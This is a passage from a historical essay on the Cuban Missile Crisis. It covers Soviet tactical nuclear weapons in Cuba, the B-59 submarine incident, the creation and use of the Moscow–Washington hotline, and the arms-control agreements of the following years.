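Kennedy knew about the missiles in Cuba that could reach American cities, but not that Soviet troops there also had 98 tactical nuclear warheads, which are smaller weapons for battlefield use. The National Security Archive (2013) lists 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for IL-28 aircraft.

American planes photographed a Luna launcher in Cuba on 25 October. The launcher could fire either conventional or nuclear rockets, but American planners discounted the possibility that Cuba held nuclear warheads for it. They also mistook the cruise missiles there for a conventional coastal defence weapon. They were preparing to invade with more than 90,000 soldiers.

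General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, revealed the tactical weapons at a conference in Havana in January 1992. Stars and Stripes (1992) reported that there were nine, and quoted McNamara as saying he had "never in my wildest dreams" believed such weapons were there. Later documents put the number at 98. In 2008 Dobbs reported in Vanity Fair that Soviet troops had moved nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American base at Guantánamo Bay at dawn on 27 October, without Washington knowing.

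Historians disagree about whether Soviet commanders in Cuba had permission to fire their tactical nuclear weapons. In September 1962 the defence ministry drafted an order that would have let them do so if the Americans attacked and the commanders could not reach Moscow. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, never signed it, but Gribkov and other veterans said that commanders had received the same instructions orally. On 27 October Malinovsky sent a cable forbidding them to use the weapons without an order from Moscow.

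The Archive's editors conclude that Soviet troops would almost certainly have fired nuclear weapons at an American landing, which seems too confident given the cable banning their use without Moscow's approval. But the troops could physically fire the weapons without a code from Moscow, and other Soviet officers had just shot down a U-2 against orders. Kennedy could not weigh this risk when he considered an invasion, while Khrushchev knew of it and was worried enough to send the ban.

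Khrushchev's government also acted on this danger after the crisis. The settlement did not cover the tactical weapons, because the Americans did not know they were there, and in early November Moscow planned to leave them in Cuba and eventually train Cubans to use them. Anastas Mikoyan, who was negotiating with Castro, changed his mind about the plan because he decided that Moscow could not control Castro. Castro had ordered his gunners to fire on American planes and had told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an "unpublished law", which he had probably made up, forbade the Soviet Union to give nuclear weapons to other countries. The warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

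Moscow's withdrawal of the warheads is unusually good evidence that a frightening experience led to restraint. The Americans had not asked for it and nobody was watching, so Moscow was not trying to impress anyone. But Moscow had another reason to withdraw them, because the discovery of more hidden warheads could have restarted the crisis. Mikoyan also feared a reckless ally in particular, so the lesson he drew was narrower than a general fear of nuclear war.

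### B-59 and Vasili Arkhipov

Four Soviet diesel submarines left Kola Bay, in the Arctic, for Cuba on 1 October. The US Navy did not know that each carried one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

On 24 October the Navy specified four or five harmless explosions as the signal for submarines to surface. The State Department passed this on to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine captains later said they never received it. Some of the explosions may also have been louder than planned. John Peterson, a former lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, said in 2002 that his crew resented having only practice charges. They packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes so that the grenades would explode next to the hull, according to an account on the National Security Archive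 website.

By 27 October the crew of B-59 were exhausted. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was on board with the captain, Valentin Savitsky. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* records a 1997 talk in which Arkhipov recalled temperatures on the submarines of 50°C and above, bad air, too little drinking water, and men fainting at their posts.

The best-known account of what happened next comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on B-59. Mozgovoi (2002) published his recollections in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. Orlov said that Savitsky, hearing explosions while the submarine was under water, ordered the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky then calmed down, talked to Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

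Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a different version in 2012. He said Savitsky panicked after B-59 surfaced, when American planes flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns. Savitsky thought the war had begun, and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so Savitsky could not get below. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

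Arkhipov said nothing about a nuclear order or his own part. He described the searchlights and more than 300 shells, and said a captain in that position might have dived without thinking and then assumed he was at war. But in his account, the lights had blinded Savitsky, and by the time he could see again it was clear the plane was firing past the submarine. The National Security Archive (2022) takes this as implicit confirmation of the story. It might equally be a partial denial, since Arkhipov was angry about the 1995 newspaper article that first reported the incident, and he accused its author of trying to defame the Soviet military.

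Two other officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also said that Savitsky called for the torpedo. The Archive uses their accounts as evidence of a panic after the submarine surfaced, but according to Peace News, they and Orlov all said he gave the order under water.

Several men who served with Savitsky agreed that he called for the torpedo, so he probably did. It is less clear that he came close to firing it. Launching the torpedo would have taken a separate order, and the account with Peterson's story adds that two other officers would have had to confirm it. Arkhipov was probably important in calming him, but Orlov also mentions Maslennikov, and in Ketov's version a blocked stairway played a part. The historian Martin Sherwin went further and wrote that chance had averted a global nuclear war by putting Arkhipov on that submarine. That is true only if, without Arkhipov,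 Savitsky would have fired and the Americans would have responded with much more than an attack on the submarine.

Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, thinks bad communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Kennedy knew submarines were there and feared a clash with one. In a passage of Robert Kennedy's memoir that Arkhipov quoted, the president asked whether they could avoid having their first exchange with a Russian submarine, "almost anything but that". But he was thinking of an ordinary naval fight. Khrushchev probably did not hear about Savitsky's order, because the submarine commanders left any incident on B-59 out of the report they drafted for a debriefing in Moscow in January 1963.

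### Why control loosened

These incidents happened close together, which *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) argues was no coincidence. Soldiers in barracks follow routines and pay attention to promotion and the official chain of command. When they are in the field and expect an attack, they think about survival, and the officer beside them matters more than a distant headquarters. The Soviet crew that shot down Major Anderson had been up all night waiting for an invasion and had trained for years to expect bombers after a reconnaissance plane.

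Peacetime routines can become dangerous in a crisis too. Maultsby's flight was a scheduled one that nobody had thought to cancel, and the fighters sent to meet him carried nuclear missiles because of the alert. Commanders also have to give submarine crews the ability to fire before giving them permission, since a submerged submarine may be impossible to reach. The Soviet captains had that ability from the day they left port.

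Glaeser adds that each leader thought the other still had full control of his forces. Kennedy and his advisers assumed that the Kremlin had ordered the attack on Anderson's plane, and many advisers took it as a sign that Khrushchev no longer wanted to negotiate. A local mistake could therefore look like an intentional escalation and provoke a deliberate response.

This explains why an alert makes accidents more likely and more dangerous, but not how likely any of them was to start a war. Local officers can also stop a mistake. Glaeser cites a report that an American missile crew on Okinawa received a launch order the same day, and that a sceptical officer questioned it until his superiors withdrew it. No document has yet confirmed the story, which became widely known in 2015.

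Glaeser considers an American invasion the greatest danger of the crisis. He thinks Kennedy would more likely than not have ordered one if Khrushchev had refused to back down, because anticommunist voters and politicians left Kennedy little choice. The Kennedy brothers told each other during the crisis that Congress would have impeached the president if he had done nothing. On October 27 the Joint Chiefs recorded that Kennedy had "a feeling that time is running out" (National Security Archive, 2022). But he still had an alternative to invasion, the Cordier plan for a public missile trade through the United Nations.

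### Kennedy's estimate of the odds

People who argue that the crisis was extremely dangerous often quote Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war were "between one in three and even". Theodore Sorensen reported the estimate in a biography published in 1965, two years after Kennedy's death. He was recalling a remark Kennedy made after the crisis.

The figure comes second-hand from Sorensen, a loyal aide who later cut the missile trade out of Robert Kennedy's memoir. He had some reason to stress the danger, since a greater danger made President Kennedy's success more impressive. Nobody recorded how the president arrived at the number.

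It is also unclear what kind of war he meant. Graham Allison treats the figure as the risk of nuclear war, but American Heritage gives it as the chance of "armed conflict". Suppose the chance of armed conflict was one in three, and one such conflict in ten would have become nuclear. The chance of nuclear war would then have been about 3 per cent, and two rivals could go through five such crises with about an 84 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war, compared with 13 per cent on Allison's reading.

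One in ten is only an illustration, and it may be too low because there were tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Kennedy did not know about them, so if he meant the odds of any armed conflict, he probably underestimated how easily it could become nuclear. His estimate is better evidence of how frightened he was than of the true risk.

### The case that the risk was low

In *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*, the lawyer Theodore Voorhees argues that the world was never close to nuclear war. He compares the missile crisis with the tank confrontation at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin a year earlier, which Kennedy and Khrushchev ended within hours. He thinks their threats in both cases were mostly posturing. In his view, neither man believed the dispute was worth even a conventional battle, and each could overrule his advisers and settle whenever he wanted.

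Voorhees also argues that Khrushchev saw the quarantine as a sign of caution and was relieved. Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Voorhees puts the lead at twenty to one, but the total stockpiles Glaeser cites, 25,540 American warheads and 3,346 Soviet, put it nearer eight to one. Within days, Voorhees says, the two leaders were competing to offer generous terms. When the Soviet crew shot down Anderson's plane, Khrushchev was furious and Kennedy did not retaliate. Voorhees sees this as proof that the leaders would not let an accident start a war.

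Most historians disagree with Voorhees. Cockburn (2021), in *Defensive, Not Aggressive*, writes of a consensus that the world was on the brink. But part of Voorhees's case is widely accepted. Dobbs, whose book stresses the danger, told New Hampshire Public Radio's *On The Brink* (2008) that by the end Kennedy and Khrushchev were "pretty much on the same side". Sheldon Stern, a historian of the ExComm tapes who helped Voorhees find a publisher, agrees that Kennedy would never have chosen nuclear war.

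Stern and Voorhees disagree mainly about how much the leaders' intentions mattered. In his History News Network review of Voorhees's *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (2020), Stern objects that Khrushchev could not manage the details of a secret operation more than 6,000 miles away, especially when messages took hours to arrive. At least one Soviet commander moved nuclear warheads to his missile site without permission. Voorhees presumes that Savitsky, a Soviet submarine captain, knew what the US Navy's signals meant, but Stern cites Dobbs's finding that Moscow never explained them to the submarine crews.

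Stern's argument is more convincing, because Kennedy had no chance to show restraint over Maultsby or B-59. Stern also says that if the crisis could be repeated a hundred times, it is almost inconceivable that it would end peacefully every time. That is a good reply to Voorhees's claim that peace was essentially inevitable, but it does not show that the risk was high. Even if the risk of war were only 1 per cent each time, the chance of at least one war in a hundred repetitions would be about 63 per cent.

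Voorhees's account, like Craig and Radchenko's history of Khrushchev's views, suggests that the leaders had less to learn from the crisis than the fear theory assumes.

### How frightened the public was

Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, reexamined the surveys and found much less fear than accounts of the crisis often describe. Those accounts portray a country close to panic. The political scientist Richard Neustadt, for example, recalled that Harvard students were "literally scared for their lives".

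His evidence for the week of the crisis comes from two communities in Illinois. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed people there in the spring of 1962 and questioned 547 of them again between 27 October and 4 November. The share who had recently thought about the atomic bomb or fallout rose from 27 to 65 per cent. But only about 11 per cent had changed anything in their lives because of Cuba, and about 4 per cent had done something for their safety. The share who had thought about death fell from 37 to 29 per cent. People reported fewer good feelings than in the spring, but slightly more of them called themselves very happy.

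The sample was small and local, and interviewing began only a day before Khrushchev backed down, so many people were probably relieved when they answered. This may help explain why 45 per cent thought the crisis had made war less likely, while 28 per cent thought the opposite. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Kennedy Library Releases New Report on Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) presented the results as a sign that the country, like its leaders, had shown "grace under pressure". The library's foundation had paid for the study, but Smith's data were decades old, and Caplovitz's *In the Shadows of the Bomb* (1963) had already reported on the Illinois interviews.

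National polls are more useful for the following year. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, 53 per cent of Americans expected a world war within five years. In April 1963, 24 per cent did, and 5 per cent expected one within a year, the lowest figure recorded in the 1950s and 1960s. The share naming Cuba as the country's most important problem peaked at 31 per cent in November 1962 and fell to 3 per cent by September 1963.

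Americans also thought they had won. In December 1962, 45 per cent expected Soviet power to decline in the coming year and 37 per cent expected it to grow. Kennedy's approval rating rose from 61 per cent in mid-October to 74 per cent in November, though it was back at 61 by June 1963. This fits the view that a narrow escape makes people confident, at least among the public. But in February 1963 only 20 per cent wanted to send troops to overthrow Castro, slightly fewer than before the crisis.

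### Which fear could have mattered in 1963

Public fear of war was unusually low by the spring of 1963, so it is unlikely to have pushed Kennedy towards the hotline or the test ban. Many people still worried about fallout, but that worry began before the crisis and did not depend on it.

The leaders' fear more plausibly explains their later restraint. Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew that his own forces had done something dangerous without his orders, and Khrushchev also knew that his troops in Cuba had nuclear weapons they could fire without a code from Moscow. Both had good reason to want faster communication and fewer confrontations.

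Savitsky's order on B-59 probably cannot explain anything either leader did in 1963. The tactical weapons could have influenced Khrushchev but not Kennedy, whose defense secretary was surprised to hear of them thirty years later. Kennedy may have suspected other accidents he had not heard about, and his remark about the stray U-2 suggests that he saw the flight as part of a pattern.

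## How the Moscow–Washington hotline came about and how it has worked

The hotline is more plausibly a product of the missile crisis than the test ban is. Slow communication hampered both leaders in October 1962, and eight months later their governments agreed to set up a faster link. But the idea was several years old by then, and both governments had already raised it in Geneva.

### Proposals before the crisis

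The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*. Thomas Schelling suggested a direct link between the superpowers in 1958. In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter asking Eisenhower and Khrushchev for a telephone line, open day and night with interpreters standing by, to prevent an accidental war. Thousands of readers wrote in support. Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, says that Gorkin also appealed to Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev, who all publicly backed him.

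Schelling was working for the Defense Department in 1961 and won over some of the State Department's planners to the idea of a hotline. Other diplomats did not want the president talking to Khrushchev without their knowledge. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks, and the John Birch Society, a far-right anticommunist group, organised a letter-writing campaign against the hotline.

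In a draft memorandum of April 1961, *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link*, CIA analysts considered the arguments. They imagined a president who had seen ambiguous signs of a Soviet attack. He could tell Khrushchev what he suspected and say that he was putting his bombers in the air as a precaution. If Khrushchev had ordered an attack, he might then call it off. If he had not, he would probably see the American alert as defensive. The call would give the president an alternative to striking first. Either leader could also use the link to warn the other about a stray missile or bomber.

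The analysts also saw a serious weakness. Neither side could rely on the other's peaceful assurances, because a leader launching a surprise attack would give the same ones as a leader who was not. Leaders in a crisis also often hide their intentions to make the opponent cautious. If one leader used the link to demand an explanation that the other did not want to give, the danger might increase.

In early 1962 the American and Soviet governments submitted draft disarmament treaties to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating forum in Geneva. Both drafts provided for rapid communication between heads of government. But the Soviets would discuss a link only as part of general disarmament, and those talks were making no progress.

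### The delays of October 1962

A messenger delivered Khrushchev's letter of 26 October to the American embassy in Moscow at 4.43 p.m. (9.43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy's telegram with the English translation is marked 7 p.m., so the translation probably took a little over two hours. The text reached the White House at 9.15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours after the messenger delivered the letter.

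Most of the delay therefore came after the translation. Embassies sent their telegrams over ordinary commercial lines, and staff had to encode each one at one end and decode it at the other. A 1963 New York Times report, quoted in Dead Presidents Daily (2007), called the hotline a "direct outgrowth" of these delays.

To save time, Khrushchev broadcast his message of 27 October on Radio Moscow instead of waiting for it to pass through the embassies (Simon and Simon, 2020, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*). He announced the withdrawal of the missiles the same way the next day. The White House likewise released Kennedy's answer of 28 October to the press about half an hour before the time on the telegram to Moscow. Kennedy wrote in his answer that he was replying to the broadcast because he had not yet received the official text (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying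 President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

Khrushchev broadcast his proposal to trade the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey, so America's allies heard it at the same time as Kennedy did. This made it harder for Kennedy to accept openly.

A faster link would have helped with only some of the problems of that weekend. Khrushchev's two letters conflicted because he had increased his demands overnight, not because the first was late. Neither leader could have explained what was happening on the submarine B-59, because neither knew. But Kennedy found out about Captain Maultsby's stray U-2 that afternoon, and with a faster link he could have told Khrushchev within the hour that the flight was a mistake.

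### The agreement of June 1963

On 12 December 1962 the Americans submitted a working paper in Geneva on reducing the risk of war through "Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication", which now included a direct link as a separate measure. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, accepted the link on 5 April 1963. According to a report from that month in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, American officials showed little enthusiasm for a British hint about joining. After nineteen negotiating sessions, Tsarapkin and his American counterpart, Charles Stelle, signed the agreement on 20 June. The *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

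Tsarapkin's acceptance surprised Washington. Miller (2020) notes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that American officials attributed it to the missile crisis. Miller cites the memoir of Mason Willrich, who drafted the American negotiators' instructions. Willrich knew the talks well, but he was judging Soviet motives from the American side.

The idea of a hotline predated the crisis, but the crisis probably created the will to adopt it. The Soviets had refused to separate the link from general disarmament before October 1962 and agreed to do so afterwards, and the link addressed a problem that Khrushchev had just experienced. The crisis also made it harder for American officials to keep treating the proposal as a low priority.

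Agreement was also easy because a telegraph line needed no inspectors and limited nobody's weapons. By April 1963 the test ban talks were stuck over the number of inspections, so Khrushchev may have wanted an easy way to show progress. The line required so little of either government that they might eventually have agreed on one without a crisis, but they had not done so in the years since Schelling and Gorkin first proposed it.

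### The system they built

The hotline was a pair of teleprinter stations that exchanged typed messages, not a red telephone. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the main circuit ran about 4,800 miles by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, was the backup. Each country supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and the receiving side translated the messages to avoid losing nuance.

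The teleprinters sent 66 words a minute. At that speed Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, roughly 3,000 words long, would have taken about 45 minutes to transmit.

The designers chose text over speech because leaders talking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or say something rash that they could not take back. With written messages, leaders could consult advisers before replying, and both sides had a record of the exact words. Engineers in the early 1960s could also hardly encrypt speech well enough for such conversations.

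Text was easier to protect than speech. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history on the Electrospaces blog, both ends used a Norwegian cipher machine that anyone could buy for about $1,000. Neither government therefore had to reveal its own secret encryption methods to the other.

The machine encrypted messages with a tape of random digits. A teleprinter turns each character into five electrical pulses, which we can write as ones and zeros. Suppose a letter is 10110 and the next five digits on the tape are 01100. The machine compared the two digit by digit, sending a 0 where they matched and a 1 where they differed, so it sent 11010. The machine at the other end repeated the comparison with an identical tape and got back 10110. An eavesdropper without the tape could learn nothing about the letter, provided the digits were truly random and nobody used the same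 stretch of tape twice. Each country made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital.

The line opened on 30 August 1963. Washington's first test message was the typists' sentence about the quick brown fox, which contains every letter of the alphabet. Moscow sent a poetic description of the setting sun. Operators have tested the line every hour since, with Washington sending on the even hours and Moscow on the odd ones. They send poems, short stories and other nonpolitical texts.

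### The 1967 war

The Americans reportedly first used the hotline on the day of Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. The Soviets first used it on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. McNamara had thought the American terminal was in the White House, but it was in the Pentagon, and he had to order a hurried connection between the two.

Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and said the forces he was sending to the scene would only investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. The hotline was meant for this kind of message, since the Soviets might otherwise have thought the Americans were entering the war.

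Two days later Israel was still fighting in Syria despite a ceasefire. Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might act on its own, which could cause a clash and "a grave catastrophe". Johnson replied calmly over the hotline but ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Israel finished capturing the Golan Heights that day and stopped fighting.

Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. Simon and Simon emphasise that Kosygin dropped his threats after Johnson's reassuring reply. Both accounts may overstate the hotline's role. Kosygin was angry about the fighting and could have sent his warning through an ambassador. The Israeli halt also removed the main reason for a clash.

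### Later uses and upgrades

By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic channels were at least as fast as the hotline. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent each other thirty messages, only eight of them over the hotline. They exchanged five on 23 October, when Israel was again ignoring a ceasefire. The next day Brezhnev wrote through another channel that the Soviet Union might send in troops on its own, and the Americans raised their nuclear alert level.

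Simon and Simon think leaders kept using a slower line because it had acquired a symbolic meaning. They think a leader who chooses the hotline shows that he wants a private exchange in which each side treats the other as trustworthy for the length of the crisis. This could explain why Brezhnev went back to it on 26 October, after Nixon had publicly described one of Brezhnev's letters. But Simon and Simon studied only two crises, both of which ended peacefully, and had few Soviet documents.

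Leaders have also used the hotline to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message meant "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

The hotline's designers worried about accidents, and the closest known case to what they feared came in 1984. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Moscow used the line to explain that a missile flying over the Barents Sea towards Hamburg had gone astray. The two governments apparently did not use it in November 1979, when American computers wrongly showed a full Soviet attack, or during the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983, which alarmed Moscow. The full record is unknown, because under a 1985 directive only the president may reveal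 that anyone has used the line.

The original cable was easy to damage. A Danish bulldozer driver cut it in 1965, a Finnish farmer ploughed through it, and a thief reportedly stole twenty feet of it without knowing what it was. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links, which came into service in 1978. They added fax machines in the 1980s, so that leaders could send maps as well as text, and switched to email in 2008.

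It is less clear whether the line is still in use. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in November 2024 that the old hotline was no longer active and that the two presidents had a newer protected channel with video, according to The Star's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024). In June 2026, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the hotlines between the two capitals were still working, according to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026).

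### What a hotline cannot do

Miller regards a hotline as worthwhile insurance but stresses that leaders can use it to threaten or deceive as well as to reassure. Its speed may also rush leaders who need time, and its messages bypass most of the officials who would normally check them against other information. In 1967, hotline messages moved so much faster than ordinary diplomacy that the leaders did not take account of an important meeting between their own diplomats.

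The hotline might also fail in a war, when leaders would need it to agree on limits or a ceasefire. Desmond Ball, a specialist in nuclear strategy, wrote in 1991 that the hotline could not keep Moscow and Washington connected throughout a large nuclear exchange.

Many other governments have copied the idea. Moscow set up links with Paris in 1966 and London in 1967. Washington and Beijing agreed on one in 1998 and added an incident channel for artificial intelligence in September 2026. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (Egilsson, 2003) argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines more for prestige than for use in a crisis.

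Some countries have refused to use these lines when relations were bad. North and South Korea have used theirs for daily business, but North Korea has repeatedly stopped answering in periods of tension. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line. China refused, and its defense ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

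## How far the restraint went and how long it lasted

After 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the air and avoided another confrontation as direct as Cuba. But they went on building weapons and testing them underground. The number of warheads in the world more than doubled between 1962 and its peak in 1986.

### Warheads, missiles and tests

The table gives estimates of all nuclear warheads and of land-based intercontinental missiles.

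| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | US missiles | Soviet missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 | 182 | about 42 |
| 1972 | 27,912 | 14,478 | 1,054 | about 1,500 |
| 1986 | 23,000–24,000 | 40,000–45,000 | about 1,000 | 1,398 |

The warhead figures for 1962 and 1972 come from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table reposted by an Indian disarmament group. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, puts the American stockpile of October 1962 about a thousand warheads lower. He also supplies the missile counts for that year. His American count is for 3 November, when the alert had raised it to its highest level. The Soviet count for 1986 comes from Soviet records that Podvig found in an official's papers and reported in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

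The American stockpile grew to 32,040 warheads in 1966 and then shrank to 26,662 by 1970, although no treaty required cuts. Most of the new American missiles came from decisions made before the crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972) reports that Kennedy took office believing that the Soviets might be ahead. He tripled the pace of missile submarine construction and doubled the capacity to make Minuteman missiles. He kept to this plan after learning that the Soviets were not ahead, and he did not abandon it after the crisis.

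The number of warheads worldwide passed 70,000 in the mid-1980s and had fallen to about 17,000 by 2013, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement (Kristensen and Norris, 2013, *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*). The large cuts began a quarter of a century after the crisis and mostly followed the end of the Cold War.

Nuclear tests also became more frequent on average. By the usual count, the two countries had carried out about 520 by the end of 1962, or some 30 a year since 1945. They carried out more than 1,200 between 1963 and 1992, or about 40 a year, nearly all underground. The yearly number fell sharply from the record of 1962, but that was an exceptional year, when both sides were making up for the moratorium.

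The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have never broken the test ban, and it ended most of the fallout from testing. Kimball and Boese note that France and China, which did not sign, kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But the ban did little to slow the development of new weapons, because the laboratories could run most of the tests they needed underground.

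### Humiliation and the Soviet build-up

The crisis may have made the arms race worse, if Soviet leaders decided that they had lost because they had too few missiles. People who believe this often quote Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. In late 1962, while negotiating with John McCloy over the removal of Soviet weapons from Cuba, he reportedly told him that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again.

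That story comes from American accounts, but a Soviet diplomat, Arkady Shevchenko, remembered something similar. He describes the usually calm Kuznetsov declaring that the Soviets would "never tolerate such humiliation as we suffered in the missile crisis" in *Breaking with Moscow*, Time's extract from the memoirs he published after defecting. He adds that whenever anyone later questioned the build-up, somebody was sure to answer, "Remember Cuba?"

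Kahan and Long argue that Soviet leaders thought American nuclear superiority had forced Khrushchev to retreat, so the American victory seemed to prove that more missiles brought political power. Cuba had also shown them no cheap way to catch up existed. Khrushchev sped up the deployment of one existing missile and kept developing two better ones, the SS-9 and SS-11, but he still refused to pay for the huge programme that many of his colleagues wanted. They removed him in October 1964, partly for that reason. Early in 1965 his successors, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, ordered the new missiles in large numbers. The Soviet Union had about 200 intercontinental missiles in late 1964 and 730 in 1967.

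There is also good evidence that the Soviet Union would have built up its forces without the crisis:

- The Soviet government had approved development of the SS-9 in April 1962, a month before the leadership agreed to send missiles to Cuba.
- Shevchenko himself writes that the military never wanted the Cuban operation. They wanted long-term programmes to match the United States, and later to overtake it.
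- In the CNDP table, the Soviet stockpile was already growing by about 850 warheads a year in 1961 and 1962. It grew by between 900 and 1,000 a year over the next four years, so there was no sudden jump after Cuba.

The last point is the weakest, because outsiders estimated the Soviet figures and may have smoothed out real changes. It also takes years to design and build a missile, so a decision made in anger in 1962 would not show up until the middle of the decade, when the number of Soviet missiles did jump. But the Soviet Union would have faced about a thousand American land-based missiles by then in any case, and its generals probably would not have accepted that for long.

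The crisis probably gave Soviets who already wanted more missiles an argument for building them, and helped them remove Khrushchev, who was resisting them. Kahan and Long date the main decision to 1965, after his removal, which suggests that the change of leader mattered at least as much as the humiliation of the crisis.

Their account also raises a problem for the view that fear taught Khrushchev restraint. They accept that he wanted to reduce the risk of war, but think he also improved relations in 1963 to buy time for his missile programme and slow the American one. If so, some of his restraint was a way of managing an arms race in which the Soviet Union was behind.

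### Tlatelolco and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in February 1967. Of the later agreements, it owes the most to the missile crisis, although the superpowers did not negotiate it. It forbids its members to make, acquire or test nuclear weapons, or to let anyone else station them on their territory, as Cuba had let Khrushchev do.

Brazil suggested a nuclear-free Latin America at the United Nations in September 1962, shortly before the crisis. Within weeks, Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened Latin American cities that had been beyond effective range, and the suggestion became urgent. In April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico announced that they were ready to sign a treaty making the region nuclear-free, and Mexico led the negotiations.

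The Treaty of Tlatelolco fits poorly with Michael Cohen's theory, because Latin American presidents had almost no control over whether war broke out in October 1962. But they were promising to forgo weapons they did not have, which is easier than giving up existing ones. Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, did not fully join until 1994, and Cuba did not ratify the treaty until 2002.

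The link between the crisis and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is weaker. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five that had tested them by 1967 promise not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Allison presents the treaty as the centrepiece of an effort that grew out of the crisis and aimed to prevent similar confrontations by stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

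The United Nations had already called for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, at Ireland's suggestion, and Rusk was discussing the problem with Dobrynin before the United States found missiles in Cuba. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the danger much more concrete. The negotiations also had to wait until Washington gave up its plan for a nuclear fleet shared with West Germany and other allies, which Moscow would not accept. The crisis may have made both governments take the spread of nuclear weapons more seriously, but it did not settle their dispute over the fleet.

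Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 Kennedy feared. The treaty is part of the reason, although his forecast was only a guess.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting the weapons they would use against each other. The agreements came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had begun in November 1969. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to a small number of interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles. A five-year interim agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

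Limiting defences made sense because each side had been building more offensive weapons to get past the other's interceptors. In the mid-1960s the Soviets began a defensive system around Moscow. American planners responded with missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, because a defence that can stop one warhead may not stop three. Soviet planners then worried that accurate American warheads might destroy most of their missiles on the ground, and that American interceptors would shoot down the rest. This gave them a reason to build more missiles too.

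Satellites and rough equality in missile numbers made the agreements possible. Kahan and Long explain that the Soviet Union refused to negotiate until it had about as many missiles as the United States, because it did not want to sign a treaty that made it permanently inferior. Missile silos are large and fixed, so each side could count the other's from space without sending inspectors. Satellites could not verify underground tests in the same way, which is partly why negotiators had failed to agree on a complete test ban in 1963.

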